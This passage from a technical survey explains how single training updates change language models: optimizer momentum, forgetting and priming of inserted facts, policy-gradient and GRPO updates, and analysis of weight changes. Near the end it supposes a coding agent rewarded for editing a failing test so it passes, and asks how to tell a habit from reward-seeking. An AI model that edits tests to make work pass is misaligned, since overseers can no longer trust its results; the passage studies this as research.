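Longer experiments gave a more consistent result. Ruscio and colleagues forked runs at updates 8, 32 and 64 and continued them for 32 updates. The reset lowered the final old-task loss, averaged over the forks, in all six trajectories that used Adam. The mean reduction was 0.127 nats for Pythia and 0.267 nats for SmolLM2. In Pythia, leakage improved by 0.227 nats, but confusion worsened by 0.100 nats.

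Part of this benefit may come from learning the new task more slowly. Ruscio and colleagues matched the length of only the first update after the reset. The first moment had to build up again from zero, reaching 19% of its normal total weight at the second step and 27% at the third, so the next few updates were probably smaller than usual. When they compared Pythia branches at the same loss on the new task, the advantage shrank to 0.026 nats at one target loss and disappeared at the other.

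### When first-order estimates hold

Ruscio and colleagues checked the ledger's first-order estimates on uniformly sampled updates from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, using the straight-line path integral. Of 19 increases in old-task loss above 0.05 nats, 17 were first-order dominated, meaning that the initial gradient accounted for most of the increase. In the other two, both at update 9 of Pythia seed 53, curvature along the history part made the increase considerably larger. The initial gradient predicted increases of 0.049 and 0.098 nats, and the actual increases were 0.100 and 0.139.

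The first-order estimate failed more seriously in a separate experiment, in which Ruscio and colleagues taught several models to sort 32 numbered objects into two categories and then taught them a second set of assignments. At update 21 of one OLMo-1B run, both history and the current gradient initially pointed towards a lower old-task loss, with a predicted change of −0.130 nats, but the loss rose by 0.288. According to the path integral, history contributed +0.310 and the current part −0.022, so history changed from helpful to harmful within a single step. Such reversals were rare, occurring in four of 421 large increases, but the first-order estimate does not reveal them in advance.

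Of the 252 paths in the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, 48 failed at least one numerical test and remain unresolved. All 48 were in Pythia, where they made up over a third of the paths. If the loss surface is roughest where the tests fail, the figure of 17 out of 19 is too optimistic.

The main findings may not extend to larger models or open-ended text, because the experiments used three models with at most 0.6 billion parameters, single-token answers and one fixed order of tasks. Forgetting can also occur without optimizer history. In one Pythia run, plain gradient descent, which keeps no such history, raised the old-task loss from 0.68 to 3.25 nats.

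### Deciding whether a change belongs to the current batch

A researcher with two adjacent checkpoints and the optimizer's state can settle the question in six steps:

1. Save both moments before and after the update. The batch gradient that the optimizer used is then $(m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1})/(1-\beta_1)$. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing the influence of training data, records the moments for this purpose. In the one-weight example, this gives (0.25 − 0.45)/0.1 = −2, as it should.
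2. Compute the history and current parts, and any weight decay, and check that they add up to the saved displacement.
3. Multiply each part by the probe's gradient and compare the sum with the measured loss change. If the gap is more than about a quarter of the change, use the path integral instead.
4. Run a control update with the batch gradient set to zero, so that only the history and any weight decay move the weights. Use an array of zeros, because many optimizers skip a weight that has no gradient at all. The real loss change minus this one is the immediate effect of the batch, including its effect on the scaling.
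5. Apply other batches to the same starting state. If they have the same effect, it comes from this kind of data rather than from this batch.
6. If the batch does seem to matter, continue the real and control runs on the same later batches for at least 22 steps, because about 90% of its push arrives by then.

Suppose the probe's loss rises by 0.050 nats across the real update and by 0.062 nats across the update with a zero gradient. The current batch then lowered the loss by 0.012 nats, even though the loss rose when the model trained on it. If other batches lower the loss by 0.010 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004, this batch's effect was typical and earlier batches caused the rise.

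## Following one exposure through the steps after it

Adam spreads a batch's push over the next few dozen updates, so two adjacent checkpoints show only the start of what an exposure does. To see the rest, including how much of the effect later training undoes, the researcher has to keep measuring:

1. Write texts the model cannot have seen, such as descriptions of invented towns, and set some of them aside as controls.
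2. Resume training from a checkpoint, with the optimizer's state, and put the other texts into a known batch.
3. Run the probes just before that update and after every update that follows. They should include the exact sentence, paraphrases, questions that require using the fact, and the same probes for the control texts.
4. In some runs, repeat the exposure on a fixed schedule.
5. Continue training on ordinary data until the effect levels off or disappears.

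Invented texts are safer because it is hard to prove that a model has never seen a real one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 8 terabytes of training data for passages of at least 40 words that overlapped with its candidate documents, and removed 156 candidates. Shorter or reworded overlaps may remain, and those can matter. In an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although its training data did not contain them in that form.

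### Invented facts in OLMo

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran this experiment on OLMo, a family of research models whose developers publish the optimizer states and the order of the training data. They resumed training the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from early, middle and late checkpoints, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

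GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. Each passage has 15 probes. Five are exact sentences from the passage, five are paraphrases, and five can be completed only by combining information from several sentences (composition probes). Every probe ends in a short target phrase, such as "Zorgon's leadership", and the score is the log-probability the model assigns to that phrase.

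The passages formed three groups of 40. The first group appeared in training ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. The second appeared at the same intervals but in a new paraphrase each time, and the third appeared only once. Training then continued for another 1,500 steps without the passages. Each batch had 2,048 sequences, and a passage replaced only part of one sequence.

Because momentum delays the peak, Chang and colleagues look for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of an exposure. Let $\ell(q;\theta_t)$ be the log-probability of probe $q$'s target phrase just before update $t$, and let $t_1, \dots, t_N$ be the steps at which the model trains on the passage. The local maximum after exposure $i$ is at

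$$t^*_i = \underset{t_i < t \le t_i + 50}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \ell(q;\theta_t)$$

Effectivity is the gain from one exposure, and retainability is the fraction of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{t^*_i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i}), \qquad \mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{t^*_N+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}{\ell(q;\theta_{t^*_N}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}$$

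Suppose a model sees a passage once. The target phrase has a log-probability of −8.0 nats before the exposure, −6.5 at the peak and −7.4 some time later. The effectivity is 1.5 nats and the retainability is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The phrase's probability rose from 0.03% to 0.15% and then fell to 0.06%, so the model would almost never produce it, even at the peak.

Effectivity is biased upwards because it is the highest of 50 noisy readings, so an exposure with no effect would still seem to have one. Picking the largest of many probe changes causes the same kind of bias. Chang and colleagues could have measured the bias in effectivity by leaving some passages out of training as controls, but they inserted all 120. Retainability becomes unstable when the total gain is close to zero, so they removed outliers.

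### How the gain builds up and fades

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and sank until the next one. Chang and colleagues conclude that models acquire facts by accumulating small gains that partly fade between exposures. The jumps were largest on exact sentences, smaller on paraphrases and smallest on composition probes. When the model saw a new paraphrase each time, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. Repeating identical text produced larger jumps on every kind of probe, but these gains faded faster. By 2,000 steps into the experiment, the log-probability was about the same under both schedules.

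The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, even when both started with the same learning rate. More pretraining did not clearly change the size of the gain.

Retainability fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t_2) - \mathcal{R}(q,t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, though the formula describes logarithmic decay. If the forgetting rate $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. A retainability of 0.65 after 100 steps would fall to 0.40 after 1,000. These are the fitted rates:

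| Model and checkpoint | Repeated text: exact | Repeated text: paraphrase | Repeated text: composition | Paraphrased text: exact | Paraphrased text: paraphrase | Paraphrased text: composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, early | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 7B, middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 7B, late | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1B, middle | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
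| 1B, late | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 7B, middle, batch of 128 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Chang and colleagues argue that models forget paraphrased text more slowly than exact duplicates, and that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. This explanation is not well supported. It fits the early and middle checkpoints of the larger model but not the middle checkpoint of the smaller one, and the advantage of paraphrasing disappears with small batches.

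The larger model's late checkpoint probably had lower rates because its learning rate was lower, since the difference disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that longer pretraining did make models retain facts better. They trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 23 groups of facts in turn and tested the models after each group. But the facts were real, so a model with more pretraining may have already seen more of them.

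Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 gives each passage 16 times the weight in the average gradient. With the smaller batch, the gains were larger but faded faster. Chang and colleagues reset the optimizer in these runs, which could have affected the result. The reset is probably not the cause, though, because the rates for repeated text at the middle checkpoint were similar (0.28 to 0.30) in small-batch runs that kept the optimizer's state.

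If the fitted line for exact sentences at the middle checkpoint continues to zero, the whole gain from repeated text is gone after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can never learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, which would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. With the smaller batch, the interval falls to 2.8 billion tokens, 37 times fewer. Most of that drop comes from having fewer tokens per step, because the number of steps falls only from 25,000 to about 10,800. Both intervals are extrapolated from about 1,500 steps of measurement.

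### Forgetting over a longer run

Banaei and colleagues followed single exposures for much longer. They reran the last 23,852 updates of OLMo 2 1B, a later model in the same family, with 7,814 documents inserted into the training data. Each inserted document had a partner of similar source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The developers' run, which otherwise used the same data, served as the control. For each pair, Banaei and colleagues subtracted the partner's gain over the control run from the inserted document's gain.

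At the end of the run, one exposure had raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. The effect stayed at zero until the exposure, jumped, and then decayed. On average, 68% of the first measured gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the exposure, when the model had probably lost much of the peak gain, so these percentages overstate how much of the peak remained.

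They can still be compared with the line that Chang and colleagues fitted at the middle checkpoint. Rescaled to start 495 updates after the exposure, that line predicts about 72%, 41% and 15%. The agreement is surprisingly good for a different model and different texts, though some of it may be luck. The line does worse over longer periods. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, it predicts that about 4% of the first measured gain remains at the end, but Banaei and colleagues measured 21%. Their learning rate fell steadily to zero, which would have slowed forgetting towards the end.

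The checkpoints show that documents inserted early in the run had a larger initial effect than those inserted late, but lost more of it. Documents inserted before update 4,000 gained 0.0843 nats per token at first and kept 21% of that gain, while those inserted after update 20,000 gained only 0.0217 and kept 82%. Both groups therefore had a gain of about 0.018 nats per token at the end of the run. Because these remaining gains are about equal, looking only at the final model would make it seem as if the model had forgotten nothing.

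This balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *Hubble* (2025), models that saw the inserted texts only early in training remembered them less well than models that saw them late.

The final effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. On scientific papers, it was 0.0232 nats per token after one exposure, 0.0802 after four and 0.7258 after 32. After later training on instructions and rewards, 89% of the average single-exposure effect remained.

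### From likelihood to usable knowledge

A higher log-probability on the exact text may only mean that the model has learned its wording. Banaei and colleagues inserted the marked-up LaTeX source of some papers, then measured the effect on plain text extracted from the same papers' PDFs. The effect on the plain text was 35% as large as the effect on the LaTeX (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%), so much of what the model gained from an exposure depended on the form of the text rather than its content.

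A model can also assign a higher likelihood to a fact without being able to answer questions about it. During a training run of 100,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted how often invented facts appeared to keep a likelihood score near a target. The score ended at 0.05, close to the target of 0.08, but the model answered only 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between repeating a fact and using it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One training method repeated the statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact.

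One test question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts an answer that only says Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, but strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples.

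More training on the same statement didn't close the gap, but training on rewordings and recall questions reduced it from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even without examples of how to apply the fact. Varied wording therefore seems to make a fact easier to use, as well as easier to recognize in a paraphrase.

### When a model stops answering

O'Neill and colleagues then trained the smaller model on 20 facts in sequence, using LoRA and merging each change into the weights before starting the next fact. At the end, they tested the model on the first 19. Strict accuracy was 1% when each fact had been taught with a repeated statement and 46% when each had been taught with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

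They taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training method for the first fact and for the later ten separately to find out which mattered. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact.

| First fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention depended almost entirely on how the model learned the later facts. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the weight changes. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the advantage of varied examples may come partly from smaller updates.

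After training on the 20 facts, there were 54 cases across three training runs in which the model gave no strictly correct answer to any question about a fact it had learned by repetition. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact, and in these cases a median of 69% of the original gain remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from facts the model had learned later. Newer facts may have replaced older ones in the model's answers while the weights still partly encoded them, so a failed answer does not prove that training erased the fact.

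The 69% doesn't prove that the fact survived either, because the measure compares each statement's log-probability with its value in the original model, not with that of invented facts the model never learned. Suppose a statement rose from −40 nats to −20 during training and had fallen to −26.2 by the end. It would have kept 13.8 nats of its 20-nat gain, or 69%. But if training had made odd claims in this style more probable in general, so that statements of unlearned facts also rose by 6 nats over the sequence, only 7.8 nats of the remaining gain would be specific to that fact. O'Neill and colleagues also note that they did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered. The model had also deteriorated in general, and its average score on an unrelated benchmark fell from 81.0% to 62.3% even with varied examples.

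Early in training, Cao and colleagues' models sometimes seemed to lose a group of facts abruptly, then recovered it after learning an unrelated group, without seeing the lost facts again. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) offers weaker evidence of recovery. It reports that mixing some of the original examples back into training restored forgotten knowledge, but the model may have relearned it from those examples. A fairer test would compare how many exposures the model needs to relearn a forgotten fact with how many it needs to learn a comparable new one.

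### Spillover from a new text

An exposure can also change what a model predicts in contexts unrelated to the text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. After training on a strange passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to predict vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

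They wrote 1,320 such texts with a language model. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. For a keyword $x$, its original context $c$ and a set of unrelated prompts $p_j$ on the same theme, they defined

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(x \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(x \mid c)}, \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \operatorname{mean}_j \frac{P_{\text{after}}(x \mid p_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(x \mid p_j)}$$

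The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to a text's keyword before training on that text. Training on the text primed the model when this probability was below about one in a thousand and had little effect when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern was already clear after three exposures 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker on prompts about a different theme.

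In most of their experiments, though, the text was one of only eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. A single passage in an OLMo batch of 2,048 sequences has 1/256 as much weight in the average gradient. Averaging ratios can also exaggerate the effect. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand on one prompt and stays the same on another, the score is 50.5, even though the model would still hardly ever use the word. Sun and colleagues did check that higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword in generated text.

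Sun and colleagues don't have a full explanation for priming. A surprising keyword produces a larger error signal and needs a larger weight change, which could have a greater effect on unrelated contexts. Memorization and priming rose together over the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. In a separate experiment that supports the role of surprise, the researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had primed PaLM 2 most, adding intermediate ideas that made the keyword easier to predict. Median priming fell by 75%, and the model still memorized the original text. In another test, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact, so the two seem to depend partly on different weight changes.

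The closest evidence from 2026 concerns whole categories of text, not single keywords. In a study by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that were never in the training data still gained 0.0421 nats per token over the control run, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own exposure. Papers made up about 90% of the inserted text. Hardware differences between the runs may have contributed, but two of the developers' own runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average. This spillover can cause serious errors. When the researchers compared 13 of the papers outside the training data with forum posts instead of other papers, their test wrongly identified the 13 papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

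Spillover can expose private information. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some email addresses became extractable from a model after training steps that did not include them.

The researcher can separate a learned fact from this kind of shift by measuring the same answer in contexts where it is wrong. If "vermilion" gains 1.5 nats in a paraphrase of the sentence about joy and an average of 0.9 nats in prompts about sand and water, only 0.6 nats of the increase are specific to joy. The rest is a general shift toward a recently trained word.

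## Comparing a policy before and after an update on one action

In supervised training, each example makes the model more likely to produce the text in that example. Reinforcement learning can also make the model less likely to repeat something it did, and the lost probability may go to another answer that received no reward.

### From a reward to an update

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up an answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the complete response as one action, which leads to the same update. The reward $R$ is a number that a grader assigns, such as 1 for a correct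 answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward in that state.

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J$, which is the sum over actions of each action's probability times its reward. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

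The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always add up to one. The update for one sampled action is therefore

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, A\, \nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a \mid s)$$

This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992. For a whole answer, $\log\pi$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model produced. If an agent calls a tool, the tool's reply stays in the context but adds no term to the sum.

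An action affects the weights only when an update uses it, so the researcher saves the model's state before and after that update. The record should also contain the trajectory, its log-probabilities when the model sampled it, its reward and advantage, and the rest of the batch. One batch can produce several updates, so the researcher needs to identify which one used the action. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) split each batch of answers into two or four parts and made a separate update from each. By the last part, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the answers.

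### Two updates worked by hand

Suppose a policy has only three actions, and the update changes their logits directly. Each logit then changes by the error signal from the one-step decomposition, with its sign reversed, times the step size and the advantage. If $\mathbb{1}[j=a]$ is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others, the change is

$$\Delta z_j = \eta A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=a] - \pi_j\big)$$

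With three actions at probability 0.333 each, an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.3, the update raises the chosen action's logit by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. The chosen action's probability rises to 0.403, and the other two fall to 0.299 each. A first-order estimate like the one in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives 0.400 for the chosen action.

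A penalty can have a stranger effect. Here the third action gets an advantage of −1, with a step size of 1:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (penalized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logit change | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Probability after | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 |

The second action loses more than a quarter of its probability although it received no penalty. Its logit rose, but the first action's logit rose much more, and an action's probability depends on its logit relative to the others.

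To first order, an unpenalized action gains probability only if its current probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities minus the penalized action's probability. Here that threshold is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, so only the first action gains. If the update had penalized the first action instead, the threshold would be 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16, and both other actions would gain, ending at 0.280 and 0.127. Penalizing a likely action therefore spreads its probability across the other actions, while penalizing an unlikely one can raise the probability of the most likely action and lower the rest.

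### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a model with a single output, they prove that penalizing a label lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. They describe the other changes only as trends. Likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, especially when the distribution is peaked, as it usually is in language models, or when the penalized label was already unlikely.

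Ren and Sutherland used the effect to explain why preferred answers, like rejected ones, often become less likely during direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed dataset. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, as did their paraphrases, though the probability of the rejected ones fell faster. To see where the lost probability went, they also tracked the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data.

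This is good evidence that the distribution became more peaked. It's weaker evidence that the tokens that were most likely at the start became more likely, because the researchers picked the most likely tokens afresh at each measurement. They also measured only every 25 updates, so the curves show the accumulated effect of many updates.

Another difficulty, which Ren takes up in his 2025 thesis, is theoretical. DPO rewards one answer and penalizes another, and the squeezing cancels if both pushes are equally strong and apply in the same context. In the three-action example, rewarding the second action while penalizing the third changes the logits by 0, +1 and −1. The favourite's probability then falls from 0.70 to 0.547, and the second action's rises to 0.425.

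Ren answers that two real responses share a context only until they first differ. After that, the reward and the penalty apply in different contexts and no longer cancel fully. He tested this on a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Using only rewards on random sequences flattened the model's predictions. Adding equally strong penalties on other random sequences made the predictions more peaked. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that penalties make prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

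If squeezing causes the damage, making the rejected answers more likely before penalizing them should help. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both answers in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. Other responses lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as judge, this model was preferred to the ordinary one in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as judge, it was preferred in 60% after four passes.

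### When the update depends on other samples

Much recent reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The same answer with the same reward can therefore get very different updates. With eight answers, a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

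| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so raising one lowers others. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a question contributes no gradient if all the rewards are equal. This can happen even when every answer is correct and gets full reward.

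An update can also make an output more likely even though its reward was negative. *RLP* (2025) gives a numerical example with four equally likely pieces of reasoning, whose rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The last is the least harmful, so its advantage is positive, and one update raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.293.

Leave-one-out controls are complicated because removing one answer changes the advantages of the others. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73. If the researcher removes one of them and recomputes, the other's advantage rises to +2.45. If the removed answer was the only correct one, the remaining seven have equal rewards and the group's update disappears. Setting only the answer's own advantage to zero and keeping the others fixed isolates its direct effect on the update. Recomputing the advantages also captures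 its effect through the other answers' advantages. Both controls are reasonable, but the researcher has to report which one they used.

### Experiments on a single reinforcement update

Few published experiments seem to compare a language model's behaviour before and after a single reinforcement learning update. Teams have measured how the weights change in single steps, but those measurements don't show what the policy learned. The updates also look sparse in these measurements because the weights are compared as 16-bit copies.

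Deng and colleagues compared the behaviour of three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, before and after an update. They used mathematics questions for which the model's eight answers included both right and wrong ones. For each question, they restored the original weights, made one GRPO update, and measured how the log-probability of the same correct answers changed. As a control, they repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero.

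Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely, even though the update rewarded them. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. In the DeepSeek model, it affected a significant share of the questions. The control usually produced much larger gains, so the penalties on wrong answers were reducing the likelihood gains of correct ones.

Similarity between correct and incorrect answers is much of the reason that some correct answers gain little likelihood after a GRPO update. For example, one wrong answer to the question of how many odd primes are below 30 lists the primes correctly and sets up the right comparison, but then drops 29 and arrives at eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of that answer equally, including the reasoning it shares with the correct ones. Deng and colleagues used a simplified model of the network to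 build a score from this overlap. The ten questions with the highest scores included five or six of the ten whose correct answers gained the least likelihood, compared with about two expected by chance. Removing the penalty from the tokens identified as responsible under the theory also raised the correct answers' likelihood more than removing it from randomly chosen tokens.

This mechanism differs from squeezing, which can strengthen the model's most likely answer even when that answer has nothing in common with the penalized one. Both can operate at once, and squeezing may help if the most likely answer is correct. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, some correct answers gained more with the penalties than without them.

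Ren describes a version of the test with 40 questions and an enlarged learning rate, which exaggerates any effect that grows faster than the step size. The test scores only answers used in the update, and higher likelihood on those is a poor guide to ability. When Deng and colleagues trained the Qwen mathematics model fully without penalties, its average over five benchmarks was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalties only on the tokens that are harmful according to the theory gave 41.9%, but most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO comes from one extra problem solved on a 30-question test.

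Agents may have similar problems. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use search tools, and predicts the most harm when wrong responses are improbable or resemble correct ones. According to *Gradient Coupling* (2025), squeezing can cause a penalty to make a mistake more likely.

### Measuring both states on the same saved situations

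Deng and colleagues scored the same saved answers before and after each update. Scoring new answers from each policy would have measured something else, because updating a policy also changes the situations in which it acts.

Suppose a coding agent makes half simple edits and half complicated ones. It runs the tests after 20% of simple edits and 80% of complicated ones, or 50% overall. An update then makes it choose complicated edits 80% of the time, without changing how often it tests after either kind. The overall testing rate rises to 68% only because the agent makes more complicated edits, but the rise could be mistaken for the agent learning to test its work more. On saved situations of each kind, the probability of running the tests would be the same before and after the update.

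If $f_t(s)$ is the probability of some action in situation $s$ at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the distribution of situations that the policy visits, the total change splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_{t+1}}[f_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_{d_t}[f_t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_t}[f_{t+1} - f_t]}_{\text{same situations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_{t+1}}[f_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_{d_t}[f_{t+1}]}_{\text{different situations}}$$

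The second part can be a real consequence of the update, and it may matter more to someone deploying the agent, but it isn't a change in how the policy acts in a given situation. A set of situations saved only from the old policy may also leave out ones the new policy has started to reach, so it's worth saving some from each and running both policies on all of them.

Saved situations also make small changes measurable. Estimating the difference between two success rates near 50% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about half a million new attempts from each state. But the model's output directly gives the probability of a saved action, which can be compared between the two states using the same text and sampling temperature.

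The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies can be near zero even when the probability of the action under study has changed. Researchers often compare policies by this measure, which is the average log-ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones. *LoGRA* (2026) shows that the divergence has zero slope at the start of an update, while the probabilities of individual tokens can have a nonzero slope there. In the first three-action example, cutting the step size from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the chosen action's gain about tenfold, from 0.070 to 0.007, but reduces the KL divergence about a hundredfold, from 0.0103 to 0.0001 nats.

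### A reinforced action is not evidence of a goal

Suppose the coding agent is rewarded for editing a failing test so that it passes, and the update makes the agent more likely to edit tests. This change doesn't show that the agent now wants reward, because the reward enters the update only as a number that scales the gradient. With an advantage of +1, a plain policy-gradient step produces the same weights as a supervised step of the same size that trains the model to imitate the same trajectory, and the supervised step involves no reward.

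The agent may have picked up a habit of editing tests that fail, or a broader tendency to take shortcuts. It may also have begun to pursue whatever it expects the grader to reward. All three would make the saved action more probable. To tell them apart, the researcher needs situations where they would lead to different actions, such as one where the agent is told in its instructions that hidden tests will decide the score and that editing tests will lower it. A policy that pursued the score should then stop editing, while a simple habit would probably persist. But the agent could also stop because it follows instructions, so one such probe wouldn't be enough.

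Ren cautions that higher confidence in correct responses doesn't necessarily mean better alignment, generalization or reasoning. A claim about goals needs even more evidence. Many updates together might give a model a goal related to reward, but a rise in one action's probability after a single update neither shows that this has happened nor rules it out.

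## Examining the weight change itself

A probe shows only the effects a researcher thought to test for. If an update that rewarded a coding agent also changed how the model writes French, no probe about coding would reveal it. The weight change contains everything the update did, but it consists of millions or billions of small numbers, and methods for interpreting them are still crude.

### Size, location and direction

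The usual measure of a weight change's size is the relative displacement $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert / \lVert\theta_t\rVert$, the length of the displacement divided by the length of the whole weight vector. Splitting the displacement's squared length among the parts of the model shows where the change occurred. Over short stretches late in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, 64% of the squared length was in the feed-forward layers, 26% in attention and 10% in the embeddings.

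Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changed. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 moves them a distance of 1.12, but their product is still 1, so the output stays the same. Changing both to 1.1 moves them only 0.14 but raises the output by 21%.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two displacements. In a model with a billion weights, two random displacements typically have a cosine within about 0.00003 of zero, so even 0.01 is much larger than expected by chance. Random displacements are a poor baseline for consecutive updates, though, because consecutive updates share most of their optimizer history. With a momentum of 0.9 and constant scaling, their displacements have a cosine of about 0.9 even if their batches are unrelated. To find out whether two batches move the weights in similar directions, the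 researcher has to compare their gradients instead.

Some researchers compare weight changes with a direction that represents a known behaviour. To get the direction, they fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. In one experiment, the cosine between a model's weight change and an "evil" direction usually indicated which fine-tuning datasets had made the model misbehave broadly, without anyone having to find a prompt that triggered the misbehaviour. Those weight changes came from whole fine-tuning runs. A single update may be too noisy for this method, and one cosine gives little information about what the model learned.

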